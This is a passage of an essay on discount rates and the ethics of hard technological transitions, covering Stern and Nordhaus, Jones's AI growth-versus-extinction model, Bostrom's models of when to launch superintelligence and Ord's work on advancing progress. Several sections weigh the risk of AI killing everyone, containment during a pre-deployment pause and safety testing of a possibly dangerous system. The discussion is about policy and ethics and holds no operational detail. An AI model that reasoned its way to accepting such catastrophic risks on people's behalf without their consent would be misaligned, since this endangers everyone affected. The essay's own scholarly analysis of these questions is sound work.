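Here r is the social discount rate, δ (delta) is pure time preference, the discount for lateness alone, and g is the growth rate of average consumption per person. η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

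Economists call the product of η and g the wealth effect. With η at 1 and consumption growing by 2% a year, an extra pound is worth 2% less each year because people are getting richer. Adding a pure time preference of 0.5% gives a discount rate of 2.5%.

The full rate applies to gains and losses measured in money. Once they have been converted into welfare, only δ applies, because the conversion already accounts for money mattering less to the rich.

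### How Stern and Nordhaus reached opposite advice

In 2006 the British government published a review of climate economics led by the economist Nicholas Stern. It concluded that unchecked climate change would be as bad as losing at least 5%, and perhaps 20%, of world output every year forever. Stern therefore recommended immediate, deep cuts in emissions.

Stern thought it was indefensible to give later generations less weight, except to allow for the chance that they never exist. He set δ at 0.1% to reflect that chance, η at 1, and growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) notes that this was much lower than the rates in traditional climate models.

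The Yale economist William Nordhaus started from what investors earn. If capital returns 5% a year, consumption grows by 2% and η is 1, the Ramsey rule gives a δ of 3%. He recommended modest emissions cuts at first and steeper ones later. He thought much of the money would do more good in other investments until then, which would leave later generations richer and better able to pay for the cuts.

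In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) ran his own climate model three times to find out how much of the disagreement came from discounting. The model calculates the carbon price at which the cost of cutting one more ton equals the damage that ton would do.

| Pure time preference (δ) | η | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, falling slowly to 1% | 1 | $17 |
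| 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 |

Changing δ alone raised the price ninefold. But when Nordhaus also raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed saving and returns, the price fell almost to where it had started. Someone can therefore care equally about every generation and still oppose large sacrifices now, on the grounds that later generations will be richer.

Market returns are a questionable guide to the ethics of discounting. They show how people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later, which is different from what they owe to strangers born in 2150. Nordhaus is more convincing about the implications of Stern's values. If governments applied those values to everything, the world would have to save nearly twice as much and immediately cut consumption by about 14%.

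### What experts recommend and governments use

Stern and Nordhaus were further apart than most of their colleagues. For *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed economists who had published on discounting, and 185 recommended a rate. The rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%.

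They agreed much less about the reasons. The most common value for δ was zero, and 38% chose 0.1% or less, but the average was 1.1% and one expert chose 8%. Most did not simply apply the Ramsey rule. Under that rule, their own estimates of δ, η and growth gave an average rate of about 3.5%, but the rates they recommended averaged 2.3%. Those who mentioned uncertainty tended to recommend lower rates, partly because saving is worth more if the future might turn out poor.

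Philosophers also favoured 2% in a similar survey that Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) report in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The survey had only 29 participants, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. In another survey, *The discounting premium puzzle*, three-quarters of economists wanted the rate to depend on a project's risk. On average, they discounted the benefits of railways more heavily than those of hospitals.

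Not everyone agrees on 2%. Harberger and Jenkins (2026), in *Musings On The Social Discount Rate*, base their rates on how productive capital is, and arrive at about 8% for advanced countries and 10% for healthy developing ones. If a government could earn 8% elsewhere for the same future people, a project that returned 3% would leave them worse off. This argument is strong when the government would actually make the other investment and pass on the proceeds, but weaker when people alive now would consume the money instead.

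For years Britain's Treasury used a discount rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3% for the first 30 years, then 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25, and subtracted half a percentage point for the possibility of a rare economic disaster. They rounded the result, 1.875%, to 2% after checking it against bond yields and surveys, then added 1% for the risk of a typical project. The government has since cut the headline rate to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

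American practice has been less stable. In 2025 the Trump administration returned to 2003 guidance under which agencies calculate using discount rates of both 3% and 7%. According to the Cato Institute, the administration also attacked the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from one more ton of emissions, in an executive order that cited its "logical deficiencies".

### How long a bad period can last

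A simple example shows what these rates imply for a hard transition. Suppose a technology makes a country worse off by c a year for T years, and then better off by b a year for ever. The discounted value of the loss is c(1 − e^(−rT))/r, and the discounted value of the gain is be^(−rT)/r. They are equal when

b/c = e^(rT) − 1

The table gives this ratio, which is how large the permanent yearly gain must be compared with the temporary yearly loss.

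| Length of the bad period | r = 0.1% | r = 1.4% | r = 3% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 20 years | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| 50 years | 0.05 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 100 years | 0.11 | 3.1 | 19 | 147 |

Five bad years are easy to justify at any of these rates. At 3%, losing £100 a year for five years is worthwhile if everyone is better off by £16 a year from then on. After fifty bad years, the gain has to be £350 a year at 3%, £100 at 1.4% and £5 at 0.1%.

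Duration matters so much because a longer bad period adds years of loss and postpones every year of gain. The required gain grows roughly in proportion to the length of the period when the period is short, and exponentially when it is long. At a 3% discount rate, making the bad period ten times longer, from five years to fifty, makes the required gain more than twenty times larger.

Britain's new schedule gives slightly more weight to late benefits than a flat 3% rate does, because its rate falls over time. If its final rate of 2.25% continued forever, the yearly gain afterwards would have to be about 2.5 times the yearly loss to make up for fifty bad years, compared with 3.5 times at a flat 3%.

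The same arithmetic can show when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose the bad period would last 25 years if the technology arrived now, the yearly gain afterward is twice the yearly loss, and the discount rate is 3%. Waiting ten years to prepare is worthwhile if it shortens the bad period by a little over three years, even though the benefits then begin almost seven years later. If the gain is ten times the loss, waiting has to shorten the bad period by more than eight years, because delay gives up more when the benefits are large, as they were with the new seeds.

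However, part of the apparent advantage of waiting comes only from discounting. A ten-year delay moves the hardship onto people living ten years from now, whose losses then count for less. If they are no richer than people today, this discount is hard to defend as a reason to wait.

### Early harm and late harm

A high discount rate counts against a technology only if most of its harm comes before its benefits. Printing made books cheaper within decades, while the Thirty Years' War began about 168 years after Gutenberg's press. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in 1618 would have counted for less than a hundredth of a death in 1450. An official in Mainz who foresaw the war and discounted deaths at that rate might still have readily approved the press.

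Farming differs because living standards grew very slowly for thousands of years, so the wealth effect would have been close to zero and the discount rate close to δ. Even at 0.1%, a permanent gain would have to be about 400 times as large as the yearly loss to make up for six thousand bad years, which is roughly how long women in Europe took to become as tall as the foragers had been. Early farming probably did not make people worse off in every one of those years, and it supported far more people, so this calculation does not settle whether farming was worth it. But even at a near-zero rate, a temporary harm that lasts several millennia may not be negligible.

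### A poor generation paying for a rich one

The wealth effect is a reason not to ask a poor generation to make sacrifices for a rich one. Nordhaus made this objection to Stern. The Stern Review projected that average consumption would grow from about $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200. Even if climate change caused a severe loss of 13.8%, people in 2200 would still consume about $81,000, more than ten times as much as the people paying to prevent that loss.

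A hard transition can have the same pattern. An English worker in 1820 was much poorer than his great-grandchildren, so losing a shilling hurt him more than gaining one helped them. This holds even with no pure time preference. Giving his loss extra weight because he was poor answers a little of the displaced worker's complaint, but large enough gains can still outweigh that loss.

But g is an average, and a transition may leave some people far below it. Freeman and Groom propose using the same value of 1.25 for η when comparing people alive at the same time. A pound then counts 2.4 times as much for one person as for someone with twice the income. A calculation based on average growth would omit this extra weight for the hand-loom weavers, whose pay collapsed while the economy grew.

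Growth can also turn negative. Russia's output fell by almost half after 1989, so with η at 1, a given amount of consumption in 1998 was worth nearly twice as much as before the fall. Freeman and Groom use similar reasoning to recommend a rate of only 1.5% for pandemic preparedness and other projects that help most when society is in trouble. Unemployment insurance or emergency health care during a hard transition would probably warrant a low rate for the same reason.

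The Ramsey rule is also meant for projects too small to change the course of the economy. Freeman and Groom recommend no standard rate for "transformational" projects, partly because these may alter growth itself. They recommend that officials analyse the effects on welfare directly. They also leave lock-in and extinction to other methods, such as those Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman use to study technologies whose damage may be irreversible. Transformative AI would fit the description of a transformational project well. If it raised growth to 10% a year, an η of 1.25 would imply a discount rate of about 13%. Money gained a few decades later would then count for very little, because people would already be rich.

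### For and against pure time preference

The strongest objection to pure time preference is that a person's date of birth seems morally irrelevant. At 3% a year, one death today would count for as much as about 400 deaths two centuries from now. The economists Ramsey, Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod all thought society should weigh each generation's welfare equally. The chance of extinction is a good reason to give the future slightly less weight, but only because later people might never exist, not because they would matter less if they did.

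Defenders reply that treating all generations equally can demand too much of the present one. Nordhaus imagines that scientists discover a climate problem that will reduce each year's output by 0.01% from 2200 onwards. He calculates that, on Stern's assumptions, people today should be willing to pay 15% of a year's world consumption to prevent it, which he calls "completely absurd". It is less absurd than it sounds, since the losses add up to a full year's output over ten thousand years. The unreasonable part seems to be trusting a forecast that nobody will fix the problem in all that time.

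Nordhaus adds that a near-zero rate would make decisions depend on very uncertain events far in the future. Governments might start wars now to prevent a shift in the balance of power two centuries later. This worry is serious for hard transitions, because a leader could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any suffering today for the sake of a promised future. But discounting is a poor remedy, because it would also make the leader care less about poisoning an aquifer or founding a dictatorship that lasts for centuries. Rules against harming people and scepticism about long-range forecasts address the problem more directly.

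Some philosophers defend partiality instead. Parents may put their own children first, and perhaps a generation may similarly favour the people closest to it. That could justify somewhat more concern for one's children and grandchildren, but it does not obviously support a constant yearly rate, which gives much less weight to someone born in 400 years than to someone born in 300, although both are strangers.

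The case for a zero or near-zero δ seems stronger. Much of the excessive sacrifice that worries its critics disappears with a higher η, as in Nordhaus's third calculation. The choice of δ still makes a large practical difference. If η is 1, a 1% change in income matters equally at any level of wealth, so growth drops out of the comparison. Making up for a 1% loss of income over fifty years then requires a permanent gain afterwards of only about 0.05% if δ is 0.1%, but about 3.5% if δ is 3%.

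### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In the examples so far, the benefit has been certain. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Survivors keep their higher consumption for ever. Jones admits that the risk figure is "completely made up", and he chose a high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

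As people become richer, they have more to lose from dying and less to gain from further growth. Jones measures this by dividing the value of a year of life by a year's consumption. For the United States, he values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Society should keep using AI until this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this example.

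How long that takes depends almost entirely on η, which Jones calls γ. If η is 1, the ratio is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. It reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, the ratio is 7 times consumption, minus 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today, after four and a half years and a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target ratio is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should not use the AI at all.

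When η is above 1, welfare in the model has a ceiling. With η at 2, today's consumption gives 6 units of welfare a year and infinite consumption gives 7. Jones also calculates the largest one-time, immediate extinction risk worth taking for AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%, or makes consumption infinite at once.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
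| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. In the last column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

If lives don't get longer, people who care more about the future accept less risk. But with near-zero discounting and longer lives, the acceptable risk in the case of infinite consumption rises above 90%. This is largely because the example assumes that birth rates stay the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In another example, with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%. That result still depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the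 population. Many people would disagree, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing.

Jones leaves out any hardship on the way to higher growth, but his figures show how much it would matter. With η at 2, halving everyone's consumption cuts yearly welfare from 6 to 5, a loss as large as the gain from infinite consumption. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, and people discount welfare at 1% a year, a technology that halved consumption and later made it infinite would be worth having only if the halving lasted less than about 69 years. With η at 1, even a 55-fold increase would justify up to about 190 years of halved consumption.

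These calculations become unreliable at low incomes. With η at 2, the model implies that life is no better than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less and plainly have lives worth living. The general lesson is still plausible: if extra wealth soon stops adding much to people's lives, becoming extremely rich is not worth a serious risk of extinction or a long period of poverty.

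Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The forum post *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* extends his model and, in a version that corrects a coding error, finds that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, takes a much longer view. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling them. This looks like an overwhelming argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

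Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future's total value, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

By the same reasoning, temporary harm hardly matters in itself. If a hard transition destroyed all the value of a century, the loss would be one ten-millionth of the value of a billion-year future, even if later centuries were no better than this one. A technology that caused such a century would still be worth having if it reduced existential risk by slightly more than one in ten million, and a smooth transition would not justify a technology that raised the risk by the same amount. Wars and failing institutions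 would matter almost entirely for their effect on whether humanity survives and keeps its potential.

That conclusion depends on adding up the welfare of possible people without limit. It also requires far more precise estimates of risk than anyone can make. Nobody knows whether a particular war or financial collapse would change the chance of extinction by one in ten million, or even whether it would raise or lower it. Bostrom's argument therefore gives strong reasons to avoid large and obvious risks, but little help in choosing between transitions whose effects on survival are unclear. A government can, however, recognise when it has avoided severe harm to living people.

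The argument also depends on the discount rate. Bostrom says it allows for some discounting, but a constant rate would have to be minuscule. At 0.1% a year, the value placed on welfare a million years from now would be divided by a number with more than 400 zeros, too large a reduction for any realistic number of stars to offset.

Bostrom thought that people with a person-affecting view should give more weight to speed, because people alive now would benefit only if the technology arrived before they died. His 2026 model of when to build superintelligence develops this idea, and some versions of the model discount later years of life.

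### When progress also brings the end forward

Bostrom treats speed and safety as separate goals, but faster progress may itself change how long humanity lasts. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord imagines all progress, including in science, the economy, institutions and moral norms, happening one year earlier. If life generally gets better over time, everyone from then on would live in a somewhat better world than they otherwise would have.

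The total effect of advancing progress by a year depends on whether it changes when humanity ends. If the date is fixed, perhaps because the sun burns out, people lose one year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality, which may be far higher. If progress causes the end, perhaps through a weapon that someone will eventually invent, the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year like the present one without gaining another. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

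If the chance that the end date is fixed is p, advancing progress by a year is worthwhile on average when

p > quality of life now / quality of life in the final year

If the final year would be ten times as good as this one, a chance of just over 10% is enough. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. He argues that we cannot tell from the historical benefits of progress whether more speed is good, because history does not show whether progress is also shortening the future. Someone with a pure time preference could still favour speed, but only by neglecting the people who lose their year at the end.

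*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies that futures with a fixed end probably contain more value, since they last longer and belong to wiser, more widely spread societies. If so, it makes sense to act as though humanity were in one of them. But a future can contain more value just because it is longer, and Ord's comparison depends only on how good the future's last year is. The essay also concedes that slowing down is better if endings caused by progress are 15 times as likely and futures with a fixed end are 10 times as valuable.

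Another argument for speed, which the essay credits to Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage of technology. That helps if the danger builds up with each year of exposure, as it might with nuclear weapons in unstable hands. If the danger comes from taking each new step, going faster doesn't help, because humanity still has to take the same number of steps.

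In Ord's model, a temporary harm that lies ahead is no reason to hurry progress or to delay it. Suppose a bad decade is coming. Moving all progress forward by a year makes the decade start and finish a year earlier, but it is just as long and just as bad. The exception is when the bad period has already begun and life is so terrible that the current year is worse than nothing. Skipping that year would then be an improvement, even if humanity also ended a year sooner.

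In practice, technologies rarely advance at the same pace as everything else. A power loom can arrive before unemployment insurance, and Russia gave away its factories before it had reliable courts. Advancing one technology alone can make the bad period longer or more severe, while advancing institutions first can shorten it. Ord suggests that it may be better to speed up moral and institutional progress in particular, and perhaps even to delay some scientific and economic progress.

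## Bostrom's timing model for superintelligence and the people alive now

Ord's question about speed concerns humanity's whole future. Most people care more about themselves and their families, some of whom will die if a powerful medical technology comes late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people who already exist count. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, so he compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

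Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work. In *Astronomical Waste*, he used that view to argue that a delay of millions of years would be worth accepting for a small reduction in existential risk. The new paper starts from almost the opposite position, by considering the interests of people alive now.

### Launch now or never

Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability x, or provide medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. In rich countries that risk is about 0.07%. If it never rose, people would live for roughly another 1,400 years on average. Launching then raises life expectancy if

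(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that advanced AI could eventually make lifespans of 1,200 to 1,400 years possible. But the number comes from arithmetic on today's death rates, and Bostrom admits he picked it somewhat arbitrarily.

The general condition follows from the fact that someone with a constant yearly risk of death m can expect to live another 1/m years. Let m₀ be the risk without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. Launching is better if

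(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

or, rearranged,

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, without making life any better, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or one-third. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the threshold would be two-thirds. The 97% figure therefore depends on a very large gain in lifespan. Bostrom says the figure shows only when life expectancy would rise, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading.

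### How long to wait

Waiting may make the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year, which is a continuous rate of r = −ln(1 − g). Meanwhile, people go on dying. If p is the current chance of catastrophe, it stops being worth waiting when

r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is how fast the chance of catastrophe is falling. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small allowance because a year spent waiting is also a year of life. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

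p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 19% (p*). That takes eight months if the risk is 20% today and about nine years if it is 50%. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, p* is about 3%, but reaching it takes less than four years even from 50%. If research removes only 1% a year, p* is 69%, so a 50% risk is worth taking at once because too many people would die before waiting helped much. Starting from a 95% risk, the best wait is still about 31 years, a figure that a reader corrected in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

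The model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a constant 1-in-40 annual risk of death, so 2.5% of people die in the first year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. If the death rate among people alive today rose to about 0.9% over the next decade, the best time to launch under the same formula would be when the risk from launching had fallen to about 7%. Starting from 20%, that would mean waiting nine or ten years instead of eight months. This correction is rough, and Bostrom does not make it, but it suggests that his short waits depend heavily on the assumption of a constant 1-in-40 risk.

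### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom next gives later years of life less weight, usually by 3% a year. This is pure time preference, without the Ramsey rule's allowance for people growing richer. It applies within people's own lives, so it avoids the objection that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant. In the choice between launching now and never, a 3% rate lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. Even a lifespan of a billion years would raise the threshold only to about 45%.

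The table shows how long it is best to wait if research removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: count years of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount later years at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
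| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting can favour either a later or an earlier launch. If superintelligence makes life longer but no better, it favours waiting, since the extra years are far away while a failed launch takes away the years just ahead. If life also becomes much better, each year of waiting is another year at today's lower quality, and impatient people mind that more. Starting from a 50% risk, discounting at 3% lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years if quality stays the same. If life becomes twice as good, it shortens the wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years. Bostrom's formulas imply that the effect changes sign when

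q₁/q₀ = 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

This ratio is only about 1.2 if research removes 10% of the risk each year, but about 3.4 if it removes 1%.

A better life after launch favours hurrying only up to a point, because it is also a stronger reason to make sure the launch succeeds. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 34%, however good life afterwards would be.

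Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth slightly less than the one before. In his model, the value of a life grows with its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power of 0.74, a figure he takes from studies of how people value longer lives. This still implies that someone would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their discounted, quality-adjusted years. Many people would surely refuse, and if so, the model should be more cautious than he makes it. Even with the 0.74 exponent, launching at the model's optimal time carries a 21% chance of killing everyone if the starting risk is 50%.

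### The old, the sick and the poor

People with few years left have more reason to want superintelligence launched soon. Suppose the risk of a failed launch is 50% today and research removes 10% of that risk each year. Without discounting, Bostrom's formula puts the best wait at about four months for someone with ten years to live and nearly thirteen years for someone with sixty. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch.

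Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and would gain most from speed. One could object that old people are better off because they have already had more life. Bostrom rejects this with an example in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30, but there is one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time so far.

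Another view is that about seventy years is a full life and that further years add little. This would justify a much longer wait, because the young would have a lot to lose and the old little to gain. Bostrom replies that old age now looks unattractive largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would trade at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

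The argument for moving quickly for the sake of the poor holds only if they would get the treatments. One reader imagined a case in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them and lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by a few hours, which would not justify any serious risk to everyone else.

### A fast approach and a short pause

Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, developers are still building a system that could become superintelligent. In the second, they have it but pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster in the second phase, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, they remove 70% of the risk a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year, and eventually to 2%.

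At these rates, the first 16 months of the pause cut the risk almost in half. Five years of research before the system exists, at 5% a year, would cut it by less than a quarter. So it is often best to hurry through the first phase and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the first phase would normally last five years and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to skip it and pause for 16 months. With a starting risk of 50%, everyone would still face about a 26% chance of death at launch.

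The advice to hurry depends on that burst of safety progress, which nobody can yet confirm. If researchers learned little from the finished system, rushing would mostly give up years of useful preparation. The model also assumes that developers can keep the system contained during the pause, and that rival companies or governments don't force them to end it.

In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is, but they run tests that it is more likely to fail if the risk is high. They do best if they choose the launch date based on the results instead of fixing it in advance. They launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing adds a year and a half to the average wait and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

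### Where turmoil enters the model

In Bostrom's model, a launch either kills everyone at once or immediately brings very low death rates, so transitional instability appears mainly as higher mortality before launch. He suggests that systems just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons, destabilise politics or set off a major war. In one version, he doubles yearly mortality during the pause from 1/40 to 1/20. If the system already exists and the risk is 20%, this shortens the best pause from 16 months to less than seven, which makes turmoil a reason to launch sooner.

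With printing and industry, much of the harm came after the technology had spread. The following illustration, which is not Bostrom's, puts the turmoil after launch. Suppose that the launch succeeds, but mortality doubles from 1/40 to 1/20 for T years, perhaps because of wars and failing health services, before falling for good. If survivors can then expect another L years, life expectancy at launch is

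20 × (1 − e^(−T/20)) + L × e^(−T/20)

After ten bad years, this gives about 857 years if 1,400 are available, and about 44 if 60 are. After twenty bad years, the 60-year case gives about 35, which is worse than the original 40.

During the ten years of doubled mortality, 39% of people would die, compared with 22% at the old death rate, a difference of more than a billion deaths. Yet if superintelligence offers 1,400 years of life, those ten years lower the acceptable risk of catastrophe at launch only from 97% to 95%. If it offers 60 years, they lower the acceptable risk from 33% to less than 10%. Mortality would have to stay doubled for about 85 years to cancel out the larger benefit, but only 14 years to cancel out the smaller one.

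So a hard transition barely counts against superintelligence if one accepts both the 1,400 years and a simple average. But the average doesn't show that the people who died in those ten years would get none of the benefit.

### Children, survival and consent

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. He set aside the wish for humanity to survive, leaving it for a future analysis of existential risk.

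That answer overlooks that people alive today have this wish, and a person-affecting view can count it among their interests. Counting it could change the results a great deal. Another reader recalculated the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk today and 10% safety progress, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

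It is unclear how much people would give up for the future. One participant pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But the sacrifice in the recalculation is small compared with what people would still gain, so even fairly weak concern for the future could justify waiting several more years.

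Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait much longer, because ordinary deaths would not be a reason to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should accept a higher risk. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, Binder's approach implies launching when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%.

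The model's way of adding up lives has another odd result. Bostrom notes that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the share of people expected to die. A reader pointed out that the simplest version then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology develop, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. Both points are reasonable, but the model doesn't include them.

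Death is also the worst outcome in the model. Another participant argued that a small group might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a serious possibility, a long life after launch could be worse than death, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives, and the driver at least asks first. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but he thinks its developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

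When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. That is true, but a patient who agrees to surgery risks only his own life, while a launch would also risk the lives of people who had refused. Even a majority vote would not fully solve this. Delay also has victims who never agreed to it, such as a patient who dies a year before the cure arrives. Still, most people see a difference between failing to save someone and exposing him to a new danger, and Häggström's demand for some form of consent seems reasonable.

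Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret or military projects, governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Häggström complains that leaving the impersonal view for later work gives Bostrom a way to disown a reckless conclusion. Bostrom defends the paper as a study of one element in a more complicated ethical view, which is a normal thing for a philosopher to write. But he also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and a reader could easily take that as advice.

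### People who would not otherwise exist

Bostrom's model leaves out everyone born after today. More than a billion children would be born during a ten-year wait, and they would have as much at stake at launch as anyone else. On a view that counts only people who already exist, these children don't matter when someone chooses the launch date but will matter by the time it arrives. This is awkward because the passage of time alone can change what the view recommends.

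Delay also changes who is born, because technology affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. This raises the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit explored in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked how many people could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

In Parfit's best-known example, a community must decide whether to deplete its resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for a couple of centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The choice gradually changes which couples meet and when they conceive, until nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If the later people's lives are still worth living, depletion is not worse for any of them, yet it seems plainly wrong. Parfit concluded that it doesn't matter morally that different people would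 exist. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life. He never found a theory that satisfied him for choices that also change how many people live.

A hard transition is roughly the reverse of Parfit's example, because the early generations lose and the later ones gain. On a strict person-affecting view, this looks very bad. The weavers of 1805 already existed when power looms spread, so the looms made them worse off. But without industry, hardly anyone alive in Britain in 1900 would have been born, so industry did not make those people better off than they would otherwise have been. Industry therefore has many clear victims and hardly any clear beneficiaries after the first few generations. Superintelligence comes out well in Bostrom's model because the people who take the risk would live long enough to benefit.

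The strict view has trouble with later victims too. A baby who died in Liverpool in 1840 probably owed his existence to industry as well, so the view seems to imply that industry did not harm him, which is hard to believe. One response is to use the impersonal view and ask whether different people could have had better lives. Another is to say that one person can wrong another without making him worse off overall. If parents could have a child only by promising to sell him into slavery, he could still complain about being a slave, even if his life was worth living.

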